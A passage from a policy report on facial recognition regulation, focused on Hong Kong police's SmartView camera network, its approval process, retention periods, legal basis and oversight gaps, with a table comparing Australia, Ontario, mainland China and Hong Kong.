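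These rules can therefore protect people from landlords and gyms but not from the police, who bought more facial recognition after local unrest. No independent body can stop the police, because the regulators belong to the same government. Even so, the protection from businesses is worth having, because a gym's leaked face database can harm people.

### Hong Kong's street cameras

Mainland China's facial recognition rules don't apply in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system. Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition in their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the network also uses AI to monitor crowds and read number plates.

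Hong Kong police have more than 10,000 cameras and plan to have 60,000 by 2028, or about one for every 125 residents. They also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. The police say that only a small number of trained officers can use facial recognition, that a supervisor must approve each use, that the system logs every operation, and that a person reviews the results (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

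*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), by the anoni.net community, collects some further details from local press reports. The approving officer must be an inspector or above. Police can search recordings for a suspect, or have the system raise an alert when a missing person appears. In an October trial, they found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half of the report. Police won't run facial recognition on every camera because, they say, computing power is limited. That is a weak safeguard, since computing gets cheaper.

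The police say SmartView had helped them solve 2,192 cases and arrest 2,831 people by the end of October. Those figures predate the launch of facial recognition, so they don't measure its effect. The police might also have solved many of the cases without SmartView.

They keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180 days. They argue that this data takes up little space and that some investigations concern crimes from months earlier. Reports differ on whether the data includes photographs of faces or just times and places. Either way, police could find out where a person they had searched for was, even long after deleting the video.

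No Hong Kong law deals specifically with facial recognition. Police rely on their general duty to prevent and detect crime, and on the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. The ordinance requires data collection to be lawful, necessary and not excessive, but doesn't generally require consent. It also relaxes its limits on using data for new purposes, and people's right to see their data, where these would hinder crime prevention. Another law requires official authorisation for covert surveillance, but doesn't treat what people do in a public place as private.

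Hong Kong's privacy commissioner can investigate complaints and order changes but doesn't approve searches. In guidance from October 2025, her office said that people don't normally expect cameras to identify and track them, so using them this way needs strong justification. A police officer told the broadcaster i-CABLE that the commissioner saw "absolutely no problem" with connecting the malls. The anoni.net community found no public response from her office by 8 November, so residents had only the police's account of her view.

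A rule that allows searches only for crimes and missing people gives people little protection if crime is defined broadly. SmartView's purposes include national security, and in 2024 a Hong Kong court jailed 45 opposition figures under the national security law for taking part in an unofficial primary election. An inspector would find it hard to refuse a search in such a case. A judge outside the force might refuse, and would at least have to consider whether the search was proportionate.

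The table compares the operators that these rules mainly concern.

| | Australia: shops | Canada: private employers in Ontario | China: businesses on the mainland | Hong Kong: police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Required for face scans, unless an exception applies | Not required by the monitoring law | Required unless the law gives another ground | Not required |
| Notice | Must mention facial recognition | Written policy, with a copy for each employee | Clear notice, with signs in public places | At the owner's discretion near mall cameras |
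| Prior approval | None | None | None, but large databases must register | An inspector or more senior officer |
| Independent oversight | Privacy commissioner and tribunal | None of whether monitoring is excessive, for most employers | None; the government's own regulators enforce the rules | Privacy commissioner, mainly after the event |
| Remedy | Complaint to the commissioner, who can order changes and compensation | Complaint about not receiving the policy; lawsuit over a serious intrusion | Complaint to regulators, or a lawsuit | Complaint to the commissioner, or a claim for compensation |
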